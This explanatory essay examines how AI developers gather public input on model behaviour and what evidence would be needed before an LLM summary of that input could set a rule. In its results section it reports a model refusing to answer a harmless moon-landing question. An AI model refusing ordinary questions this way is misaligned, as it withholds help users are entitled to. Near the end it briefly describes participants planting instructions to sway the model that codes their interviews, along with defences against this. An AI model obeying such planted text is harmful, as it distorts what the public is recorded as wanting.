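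Researchers could run a cheaper version on past events. Gelauff and colleagues cite a study that matched the platform's transcripts with the speakers' questionnaires. A model could summarise those transcripts and estimate support for each proposal, and researchers could then compare its estimates with the second questionnaire. Because people say different things in a group than to an interviewer, a good result wouldn't fully carry over to interviews. Large errors would still be a clear warning, since the model would have misjudged people who had just spent hours explaining their views.

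## What have AI developers done with public input so far?

AI developers have gathered public input on how their models should behave since at least 2023, but they have rarely let it decide a rule. The best-documented early attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned public suggestions into principles and trained a model on them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

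Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles, called a constitution. The model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers then use these choices to train it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the principles came from 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region.

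The researchers told participants they wanted help picking rules for a chatbot. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

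The sample had a coverage error that its demographic balance could not correct. The researchers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. They added this filter because pilots without it had attracted more spam. They argued that it would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of a product never discuss it, and they may want different things from it.

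To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the score is the share of one group that agreed with a statement multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, the score is 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, overall support is still about 86%, but the score falls to 0.67. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution. The result also depends on the number of groups. With three groups and 86% agreement in each, the score would be 0.64, below the cut-off.

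Sampling error could also have affected which statements were included. After moderation, 275 statements remained, with at most about 139 votes each on average. If 85% of each group really agreed with a statement, the score's margin of error would be about 0.11, even in a random sample. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, so many statements were probably included or excluded by chance.

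### The editing between the votes and the model

The researchers also moderated, merged and reworded the statements. In the total survey error framework, these are processing steps, and each could change what the public appeared to want.

| Step | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Removing statements | "The AI should report illegal activity" | A real preference disappears because the training method couldn't act on it |
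| Merging duplicates | Three statements about racism and sexism became one | An idea that many people raised counts only once |
| Rewording | "AI should be respectful" became a rule to choose the "most respectful" response | A minimum standard becomes something to maximise |
| Setting the cut-off | The 95 highest-scoring ideas | The number came from Anthropic's own constitution, not from the votes |

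The researchers matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution because they had not modified the training method and feared that a very different document might not work. They merged duplicates because participants may have submitted similar ideas without seeing each other's. But Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless", so the two documents weighted ideas differently. Nobody voted on the merged or reworded principles.

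Two or three researchers did much of this work independently and then settled their differences, which reduces individual mistakes but not shared assumptions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the editing was partly subjective and that they gave all the principles equal weight, although people probably care about some more than others. They published the votes and the code, so other researchers can test different choices.

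### What changed in the model

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour rather than forbidding bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
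|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use the Elo system from chess. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant. (Their table labels the measure "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but their text treats a higher score as better.)

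Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers on political questions that were less like the public's. This is probably because participants had asked for impartiality, and the model more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong political views and not want a chatbot to express them, so a survey of their opinions would be a poor guide to the rules they want for it.

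Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that public input can change a model, but none of its tests directly measured whether the model followed the public's principles. In a few sample conversations, the model's behaviour differed in the expected direction. For instance, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

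The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. Anthropic added one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. In January 2026 the company moved away from lists of rules. It now trains Claude on an 84-page constitution meant to instil good judgement and ethical character, according to Sibarium (2026) in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who helped write it, discusses such documents in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). A sentence chosen by public vote is harder to add to a long document than to a list of principles, because the document's parts explain and qualify one another.

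### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that when OpenAI published a new version in February 2025, it was already running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. These pilots did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives, but OpenAI said early findings had directly led to some changes.

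OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account that August. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Models wrote all four responses, three of which were meant to represent different opinions about the best answer.

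To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which does not mean that they approve of 80% of the rules. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The figure also depends on which requests OpenAI selected. For example, if agreement is 87% on ordinary requests and 60% on contentious ones, the average is about 80% when a quarter of the requests are contentious, but 73.5% when half are.

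Part of the agreement may also come from the model rather than the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document. Running the model again without the Model Spec, or with some of the rules reversed, would show how much the document contributed.

### From disagreements to proposed rules

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model read participants' rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reviewing the responses, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported those changes.

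The automated version is close to an LLM summary, and it can also miss things. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings with the same care. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own views.

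OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted and the company's reasons for refusing two others.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow persuasive political content for a broad audience, including about a named politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
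| Allow more political content tailored to particular groups or people | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended this, but wanted more research and safeguards |

The refusals are defensible because someone who ranks four responses to a single request has little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such requests. OpenAI makes this point too, and adds that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Their answers could accurately record their first impressions but still be a poor basis for a rule.

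OpenAI alone decided which preferences to set aside, and it said it would be less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) concludes that the company, not the people surveyed, keeps final authority. Because OpenAI published its reasons rather than only announcing the change it adopted, outsiders can at least argue with its decisions.

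### Later work at OpenAI and Meta

In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset from the same participants. For each request, they had rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the dataset. One keeps about 15,000 criteria, including conflicting ones. The other uses a language model and human review to reduce them to at most four compatible criteria per request.

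The shorter version leaves out some disagreements. In one example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks a chatbot how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The four remaining criteria include neither, so a reader would not learn that participants disagreed about tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, and they published the longer version beside it.

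The longer version's scoring formula, another editorial choice, multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters gets only twice the weight of one with a single rater. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so one enthusiastic participant could noticeably affect a score.

In a follow-up study with 982 people, the response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. The scores therefore describe the group better than they predict one person's preferences. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and measuring models, and say it does not perfectly represent what all people want.

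Meta has also released a dataset, which *Community Alignment Dataset* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes as culturally diverse and multilingual. Such a dataset can help developers train models for people with different preferences, but publishing it does not change any model's rules. Meta's deliberative forums with Stanford have produced reports on public attitudes, but no documented procedure for turning the results into rules.

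### What Anthropic did with the 81,000 interviews

The clearest documented effect of the 81,000 interviews is on Anthropic's research. A wellbeing study followed the interviews, and the company says it is designing further research around common worries, such as AI's economic effects.

The effect on products is less clear. Anthropic links participants' hopes for society to a programme with scientists and non-profits to learn where Claude needs to improve. It also says the interviews reinforced the importance of work already under way, so they may have supported existing plans more than they changed them.

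Anthropic's only statement about how its interview studies affect the rules for Claude's behaviour is that they "help shape how we build Claude". Neither this description nor the main report on the interviews names a rule that changed. Deriving a rule from the interviews would not be simple, because similar shares of participants worried that AI was too restricted and that it was too agreeable or permissive. Those shares don't show which requests Claude should refuse or when it should contradict a user.

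Anthropic has also used the interviews in its public communication. In the foreword to its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), it writes that many of the 81,000 users wanted more time for life outside work. It illustrates AI's benefits with four participants, including a lawyer who began reading *Hamlet* and a worker who had time to cook with their mother. Anthropic correctly describes the participants as Claude users, but it selects only hopeful quotations, even though most participants also voiced concerns.

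### Estimates, ideas and legitimacy

Developers have used public input to estimate opinion, find ideas and make their decisions more legitimate. Projects often do more than one of these.

| Project | Estimate of opinion | Source of ideas | Claim to legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Reports broad consensus, but disclaims speaking for the US public | Main use: principles for a test model | Presented as a step towards public control |
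| OpenAI's Model Spec work | The 80% agreement figure | Main use: proposals for internal review | A stated goal |
| OpenAI's later dataset | Limited to the participants | Main use: criteria for studying models | Weak, since it disclaims representing everyone |
| Anthropic's 81,000 interviews | Percentages, sometimes under broad headings | Main use: research questions | Implied when Anthropic says they shape Claude |

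If one participant suggests making a chatbot easier for disabled people to use, the idea can be good whether 2% or 80% of the public had thought of it. A claim to legitimacy depends on who controls the process and whether the public can affect the outcome.

The consensus in the 2023 experiment is weak evidence that people agree on how an AI should behave in practice. Most people can agree that an AI should be honest and kind, but they may disagree when an honest answer would hurt someone. Huang and colleagues asked about principles separately and left such conflicts to the model. OpenAI used specific requests, which brought out sharper differences, especially over political and sexual content.

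*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the 2023 experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that the method is a kind of majority rule. The group-aware score only partly addresses this, because it protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to make them a separate group. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement, perhaps because it would harm them, the score is still 0.81 and the statement gets in.

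Critics can also object that companies choose the questions. This objection applies least to the 2023 experiment, where participants wrote most of the statements, and more to OpenAI's work, where the company selected the requests and models wrote the responses. In the 81,000 interviews, participants could raise any subject, but Anthropic set the main questions. All three projects asked mainly about how AI should behave or what it should do for people, not whether a company should release a more powerful model. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could distract from public input into decisions about how AI companies are run.

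Defenders can reply that the alternative is usually a few employees deciding alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can examine a written constitution more easily than the many separate judgements of paid raters. A company responsible for harm also has good reason to refuse a popular but dangerous rule. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose work Huang and colleagues cite, argues that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come from a fair process.

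That defence requires participants to have some real influence over the result. In the instructions for the 2023 experiment, the researchers said they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but most of the rules reached only a research model. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of employees approves the final version, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says that public feedback has led to many changes. Members of the public can therefore influence the document but not vote on it.

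## What would have to be shown before such a summary could set an alignment target?

An alignment target is the set of values, rules or preferences that developers try to make an AI system follow. If developers wanted to use an LLM summary to set part of that target, and not just to inform their decision, they would have to defend every step from the words participants typed to the behaviour they require of the model.

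Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a way to organise this kind of defence. He argued that validity belongs to a particular use of test scores, not to the test itself. For example, passing a driving test can justify giving someone a licence without justifying hiring them as an ambulance driver. Under Kane's approach, whoever proposes a use must state and give evidence for each inference behind it.

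Suppose that, according to a summary of interviews, most people want a chatbot to alert a relative when an adult user seems to be in crisis, and a developer considers making this a rule. The argument for the rule has four steps.

| Link | Evidence it needs | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| From words to codes | People recode a random sample of transcripts in each major language | Missed statements, false labels, missing categories |
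| From codes to the participants' views | A closed question after the interview; different wordings assigned at random | Silence, leading follow-ups, polite agreement |
| From participants to the population | The same question put to a random sample of that population | Coverage error, nonresponse, weights that don't work |
| From the population's views to a rule | Reasons for choosing this population, this kind of opinion and this way of combining views | A perfect count of the wrong thing |

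If each of the first three links independently has a 90% chance of holding, there is a 73% chance that all three hold. Improving a link that is already strong achieves little. If the coding and the interviews each have a 90% chance of holding but the sample has only a 50% chance, the chance that all three hold is about 41%, and raising the coding to 99% increases it only to 45%. Developers may still be tempted to improve the coding, because using a better model costs less than getting a better sample.

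A survey that asks a random sample of adults a closed question about the rule can skip some of the links, because nobody has to infer the respondents' views from a conversation.

### Whose opinions, and which ones

The crisis rule would affect users, the relatives who get the alert, and anyone else in the household. Suppose a third of adults use the chatbot, and 70% of them favour the rule, compared with 50% of other adults. Support among all adults is then about 57%. A developer that requires 60% support would adopt the rule if it counted only users but reject it if it counted all adults, even with no survey error.

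Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes OpenAI's invitation to propose experiments in democratic input, which asked whether an AI should by default reflect the median person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group. No single answer suits every rule. A rule about the tone of a chatbot's replies mainly concerns its users, while a rule about persuading voters concerns all citizens. A sensible starting point is to include everyone on whom the rule could place a serious burden. The developer has to identify those people before it draws a sample.

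The summary also has to use either first or considered opinions. People who hear about the crisis rule for the first time will probably think of the lives it could save. After an hour's discussion, some will also have thought of a user whose husband caused the crisis. Considered opinions are the better guide for a rule with hidden costs like this one. First opinions are enough for judging whether a chatbot sounds condescending, because people don't need briefing material for that.

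A chatbot could brief people cheaply, and *DeliberationBench* suggests that this might work fairly well. In its experiment, most of the 4,088 Americans recruited online were assigned to discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots, while the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes, about as long as an interview with Claude, and around 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the chats didn't narrow it.

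Even a good briefing from a chatbot would be circular, because the model would influence what people think about a rule for models, and their opinions would then set the rule. Developers could reduce this problem by having people with opposing views write the briefing, as in deliberative polls.

People's general hopes for AI don't establish how they think it should behave in particular cases. A developer can't tell from "AI should look after lonely people" whether a chatbot should ever contact a relative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what people want for their own welfare and what they think best once they have considered everyone's interests and morality. Its example is a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, but that doesn't mean they think developers should offer it.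 The magic-wand question in the Claude interviews was about participants' own lives, so the answers mostly reflect what they want for their own welfare. A developer that wants to justify a rule has to ask people about that rule and mention its drawbacks.

### Combining views that conflict

Suppose the developer has three options. Under rule A, the chatbot always alerts a relative. Under rule B, it alerts only a contact whom the user has named in advance. Under rule C, it never alerts anyone. A perfect survey of 100 people finds these rankings:

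| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 10, at risk from someone at home | C | B | A |

The same accurate data support three different rules, depending on how the developer chooses between them. Rule A wins if the developer counts only first choices. Rule B wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, with 135 points against 110 for A and 55 for C. Rule C wins if the people with the most to lose decide, because they fear that someone at home would force them to name a particular contact.

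Developers can adopt a rule for combining people's preferences without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's responses and the model learns from their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system, when many people's comparisons are pooled.

The best-known theoretical argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so that a number, called a utility, can represent how much each person values each outcome. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about what is likely, that the AI's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi's theorem then shows that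 the AI's own utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here *x* is an outcome, U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the *n* people, and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because a person who didn't know whose life they would have should treat each life as equally likely.

Even someone who accepts this argument can't apply it to an ordinary survey percentage, which gives the share of people who support a rule but not how much each person would gain or lose. If a rule benefits 90 people by one unit each and costs 10 people ten units each, 90% may support it even though it produces a net loss of ten units. The calculation also assumes that researchers can compare one person's gain with another's loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that researchers can do this without making further moral judgements.

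### Limits on what a majority can decide

A developer can protect minorities by deciding in advance that some rights are not open to a vote. It can also give a veto to people who would bear a serious burden. In the copyright example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest copyright holders might have a veto. A veto works best when a small group has a strong and specific claim. If every group could block every rule, a developer could hardly adopt any rules, and having none also harms people.

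The developer could also require majority support within each seriously affected group, as well as in the whole population. This needs a larger sample. If 3% of adults are at risk from someone at home, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 of them, and the margin of error for that group is about 18 points. The developer would need around 400 people from the group to reduce that margin to 5 points, and some of them couldn't safely answer such a survey at home.

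AI & Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* describes a less familiar approach, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. One way to do this is a weighted lottery, in which a claim twice as strong has twice the chance of winning. That might be a fair way to share out a scarce service, but it would be a bad idea for the crisis rule, since users need to know beforehand whether the chatbot will contact someone.

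Minorities also need a way to reopen the decision. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that democracies let disagreement continue without a final resolution, because opposition rights and courts allow people to challenge decisions and change them later. An AI system has to optimise for something while the disagreement continues. A developer can imitate part of this democratic process by giving a rule an expiry date, recording the harm it causes and publishing the objections alongside it.

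### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the conclusion, implied by Harsanyi's argument, that people's preferences should be the alignment target. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that those preferences change with context and over time. Pooled preferences can also be unjust. If most of the people who rate a model's answers don't notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their average judgement will probably repeat it. On this view, survey answers are information about what matters to people, and the developer still has to judge what follows from them.

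Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which respects the user's values, admits uncertainty about them and avoids harming others. The people affected would negotiate the standards, and each standard should be one that nobody could reasonably reject. For the crisis rule, an objection from someone in danger at home would then carry weight even if few people shared it, and the reasons people gave in the interviews might be more useful than the percentages.

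Defenders of preferences can reply that somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and that without a count of people's preferences, the company will probably decide. They can also object that people may fail to agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, convincingly, that agreeing on a few standards is easier than ranking every possible outcome. They add that developers could sometimes use standards people *would* agree to. This gives a lot of power to whoever predicts the agreement, so a developer that relies on it should at least check the prediction with real people from the groups that stand to lose.

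*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argues that the right target is the set of principles that fair processes produce. In an abstract published by the University of Oxford, Iason Gabriel objects that aligning an AI with someone's intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't justify its behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. A fair process could offer that justification even to people whose views don't prevail. An accurate summary of public opinion can inform such a process, but its accuracy doesn't make the process fair.

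The appeal to procedure raises the problem of who runs it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists private control of the infrastructure for public deliberation among the risks of using AI this way. The same company could write the questions, supply the interviewer, code the answers and make the final decision. According to the MINT Lab, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, learning from human feedback and written constitutions all lack sufficient justification and political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality. They consider this problem unsolved, which seems right, although some procedures are plainly fairer than others.

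Revel and Pénigaud deny that a collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They recommend treating an AI-made picture of public opinion as a compass that suggests directions, and they warn against using it to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. Survey error still has meaning under their argument, because the share of adults who would say yes to a specified question has a true value that a summary can get wrong. But "what the people want from AI" has no such value until someone chooses the question, the setting and the rule for combining answers.

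*Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats preferences as evidence rather than as the final standard. It describes moral reasoning as adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together, and suggests that models can help by generating counterexamples. For the crisis rule, a model might have generated the example of the dangerous husband before anyone drafted the survey.

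### A 60% threshold and a summary that reports 66%

Suppose the developer settles on rule B, under which the chatbot alerts a contact named in advance. The developer has checked that the rule violates nobody's rights, and will adopt it if at least 60% of adults support it. The estimate from an LLM summary is 66%. The developer's error budget, its estimate of the total error, is ±10 points, so true support is probably between 56% and 76%.

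| Conclusion or decision | Does the summary justify it? |
|---|---|
| More than half of adults support the rule | Yes, if the error budget is right |
| At least 60% support it | No |
| Fewer than 60% support it | No |
| Adopt the rule because it met the threshold | No |
| Drop the rule because it missed the threshold | No |
| Pay for a better survey | Yes |

With this budget, the developer could adopt the rule only if the summary's figure was 70% or higher, and could conclude that the rule had failed only if the figure was below 50%. A figure in between would leave the question undecided.

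The budget depends on how the errors combine. Suppose it allows 7 points for the sample, 6 for the interviews and 4 for the coding. If these errors are independent, the total is √(7² + 6² + 4²), or about 10 points. If they all push the result upwards, the total is 17 points, and true support could be as low as 49%. The errors could easily push in the same direction, because people who like chatbots may be more likely both to join the study and to agree with a chatbot's suggestions.

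The developer might object that support of at least 60% is still more likely than not. If the ±10 points are a 95% interval, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that true support is at least 60% is about 88%. Adopting the rule then makes sense if wrongly adopting it is less than about seven times as bad as wrongly leaving it out. But if the developer has reason to think that its volunteers are 5 points too favourable, the chance falls to about 58%. The developer has to judge how bad each mistake would be and how biased the volunteers are, because the summary can't provide either.

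Perfect coding would reduce the total error only from 10 points to 9. Asking 1,000 randomly chosen adults a closed question would help much more. Errors of 3 points for sampling, 3 for nonresponse and 2 for wording would combine to about 5 points. If this survey also found 66% support, the range would be roughly 61% to 71%, enough to meet the threshold. The developer must choose the threshold before seeing any results. Otherwise it could pick 55% for a rule it likes and 70% for one it doesn't.

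### AAPOR's criteria and disclosures

AAPOR's task force on AI offers four criteria for judging a model's work in a survey. The last column applies them to the crisis rule.

| Criterion | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the model do the intended task? | Does the label mean support for this rule, or just a wish for caring AI? |
| Performance | How well does it do the task? | How often does it agree with trained human coders in each language? |
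| Sensitivity | Do small, reasonable changes alter the result? | Does support stay above 60% with another prompt or model? |
| Reliability | Does repeating the same process give the same result? | Do the same transcripts give the same percentage next month? |

Rothschild and colleagues ask researchers to choose suitable measures and thresholds for these before using the model, and to establish validity and performance before any substantive analysis. They set no universal pass mark. They also warn against "LLMs all the way down", in which one model produces the output and a similar model judges its quality, partly because models tend to prefer text written by other models.

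A project can satisfy all four criteria and still interview only people who like chatbots, because the criteria concern the AI's work and not who took part. Traditional survey standards do cover the sample, but neither set of standards covers how to turn opinions into rules.

The task force also requires a few brief disclosures when AI acts as an interviewer, respondent or analyst. Researchers must describe what the AI did, state whether and how people checked its work, and give the number of human respondents. They must label any synthetic responses and may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". A longer, voluntary list for studies meant to be reproducible covers how the researchers accessed the model and which prompts and settings they used.

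### Traceability and the right to object

Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult the public, proposes a different standard in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace it to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it. What people say should also connect clearly to the decisions that follow. This last requirement covers the fourth link, which AAPOR's criteria do not address.

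The two standards conflict over the written report. AAPOR's task force generally doesn't require researchers to disclose that an AI helped write it, because readers can inspect the text. But readers can't spot omissions by reading the report alone, so when a model writes directly from transcripts, Noveck's demand for traceability is the better standard, and researchers should disclose the model's role.

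Traceability also conflicts with privacy. If a summary links to the full interview of someone at risk at home, the link could reveal who they are. AAPOR's task force lets researchers withhold information when disclosing it would endanger confidentiality, as long as they explain why. One compromise would be to publish counts and short, edited excerpts, and let independent auditors read the complete transcripts under a duty of confidentiality.

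Letting participants contest how a model classified them can make a percentage less accurate. Suppose a model counts 50 opponents of a rule as supporters and 50 supporters as opponents. These errors cancel, so it correctly reports that 660 of 1,000 participants support the rule. If 40 of the misclassified opponents complain and only 10 of the misclassified supporters do, correcting the records of those who complained reduces reported support to 63%, although true support is still 66%. The researchers should still correct the records, but they should use a random audit to correct the percentage.

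A strict stability requirement could also remove rare views. A small category is more likely to appear in one run of the model but not the next, so researchers who keep only the categories that appear in every run will lose minority concerns first. They can avoid this by requiring st
able percentages but accepting one verified transcript as proof that a concern exists.

### When people know that their answers count

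People have more reason to answer strategically when they know their answers will steer a model. Campaigns already use AI in other kinds of public participation. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes political players and advocacy groups using it to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

A survey that anyone can join is the easiest kind for a campaign to manipulate. Suppose 80,000 volunteers take part and 58% of them support a rule. If a campaign persuades 5,000 more supporters to join, support rises to 60.5% and passes the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 from 250 million adults would include, on average, only 0.02 of those 5,000 people. A campaign could still change the result by persuading the public at large, but that is ordinary politics and much harder.

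The way researchers combine answers affects how much people can gain by misreporting them. On a yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold, a supporter can't do better than answer yes. If researchers average ratings from 0 to 10, someone whose honest rating is 7 has a reason to give 10. The Borda count has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, rule B won with 135 points. If 40 of the 55 people who favoured A had dishonestly ranked B last, A would have won with 110 points, against 95 each for B and C. The tactic is risky, because if all 55 had done it, A would have tied with C, the option they liked least.

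Participants in open interviews can also manipulate the results. Someone who learns how the model assigns labels can repeat the right phrases, or type a sentence that instructs the model to treat their concern as the most important. Researchers can test the model with such sentences beforehand and have people read a random sample of the transcripts. They should publish their prompts only after the interviews are over, since publishing them earlier would help people game the coding.

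The developer can also manipulate the process by asking about the rules it already favours, repeating a study until it gets a convenient answer, or announcing only the results it likes. An outside body could prevent much of this by registering the questions, threshold and analysis before the first interview and publishing the results whatever they are.

### From a neglected concern to a binding rule

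A summary needs much stronger evidence to set a rule than to draw attention to a problem. Each use in this table also needs the evidence listed for the uses above it.

| Use | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| Find a concern that developers have overlooked | A person checks the original transcript |
| Choose topics for research or safety tests | People read a random sample, including answers filed under "other" |
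| Report how common a view is among participants | A coding audit, and a closed question for anything that people may not have mentioned |
| Report how common it is in a population | A random sample from that population, with an error budget |
| Choose a default that users can easily change | A question about the specific behaviour, and a result that clears a threshold chosen in advance |
| Fix a rule that users can't change | Considered opinions, separate results for the groups most at risk, limits based on rights, outside oversight and a way to appeal |

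Finding a concern requires little evidence because a mistake wastes only some staff time. A bad default does more harm, but people who dislike it can switch it off if the setting is easy to find. That option doesn't protect people affected by someone else's settings, so a developer should treat a default that affects others as a fixed rule.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that LLMs should stay well clear of formal democratic decisions but can strengthen the informal public debate around them, and Enríquez and colleagues agree. The same division of labour would suit a company's rule for its chatbot, which isn't a formal democratic decision but can affect more people than many laws do. Models would help collect objections and find the transcripts behind them, and named people would choose the rule, publish their reasons and answer for the result.
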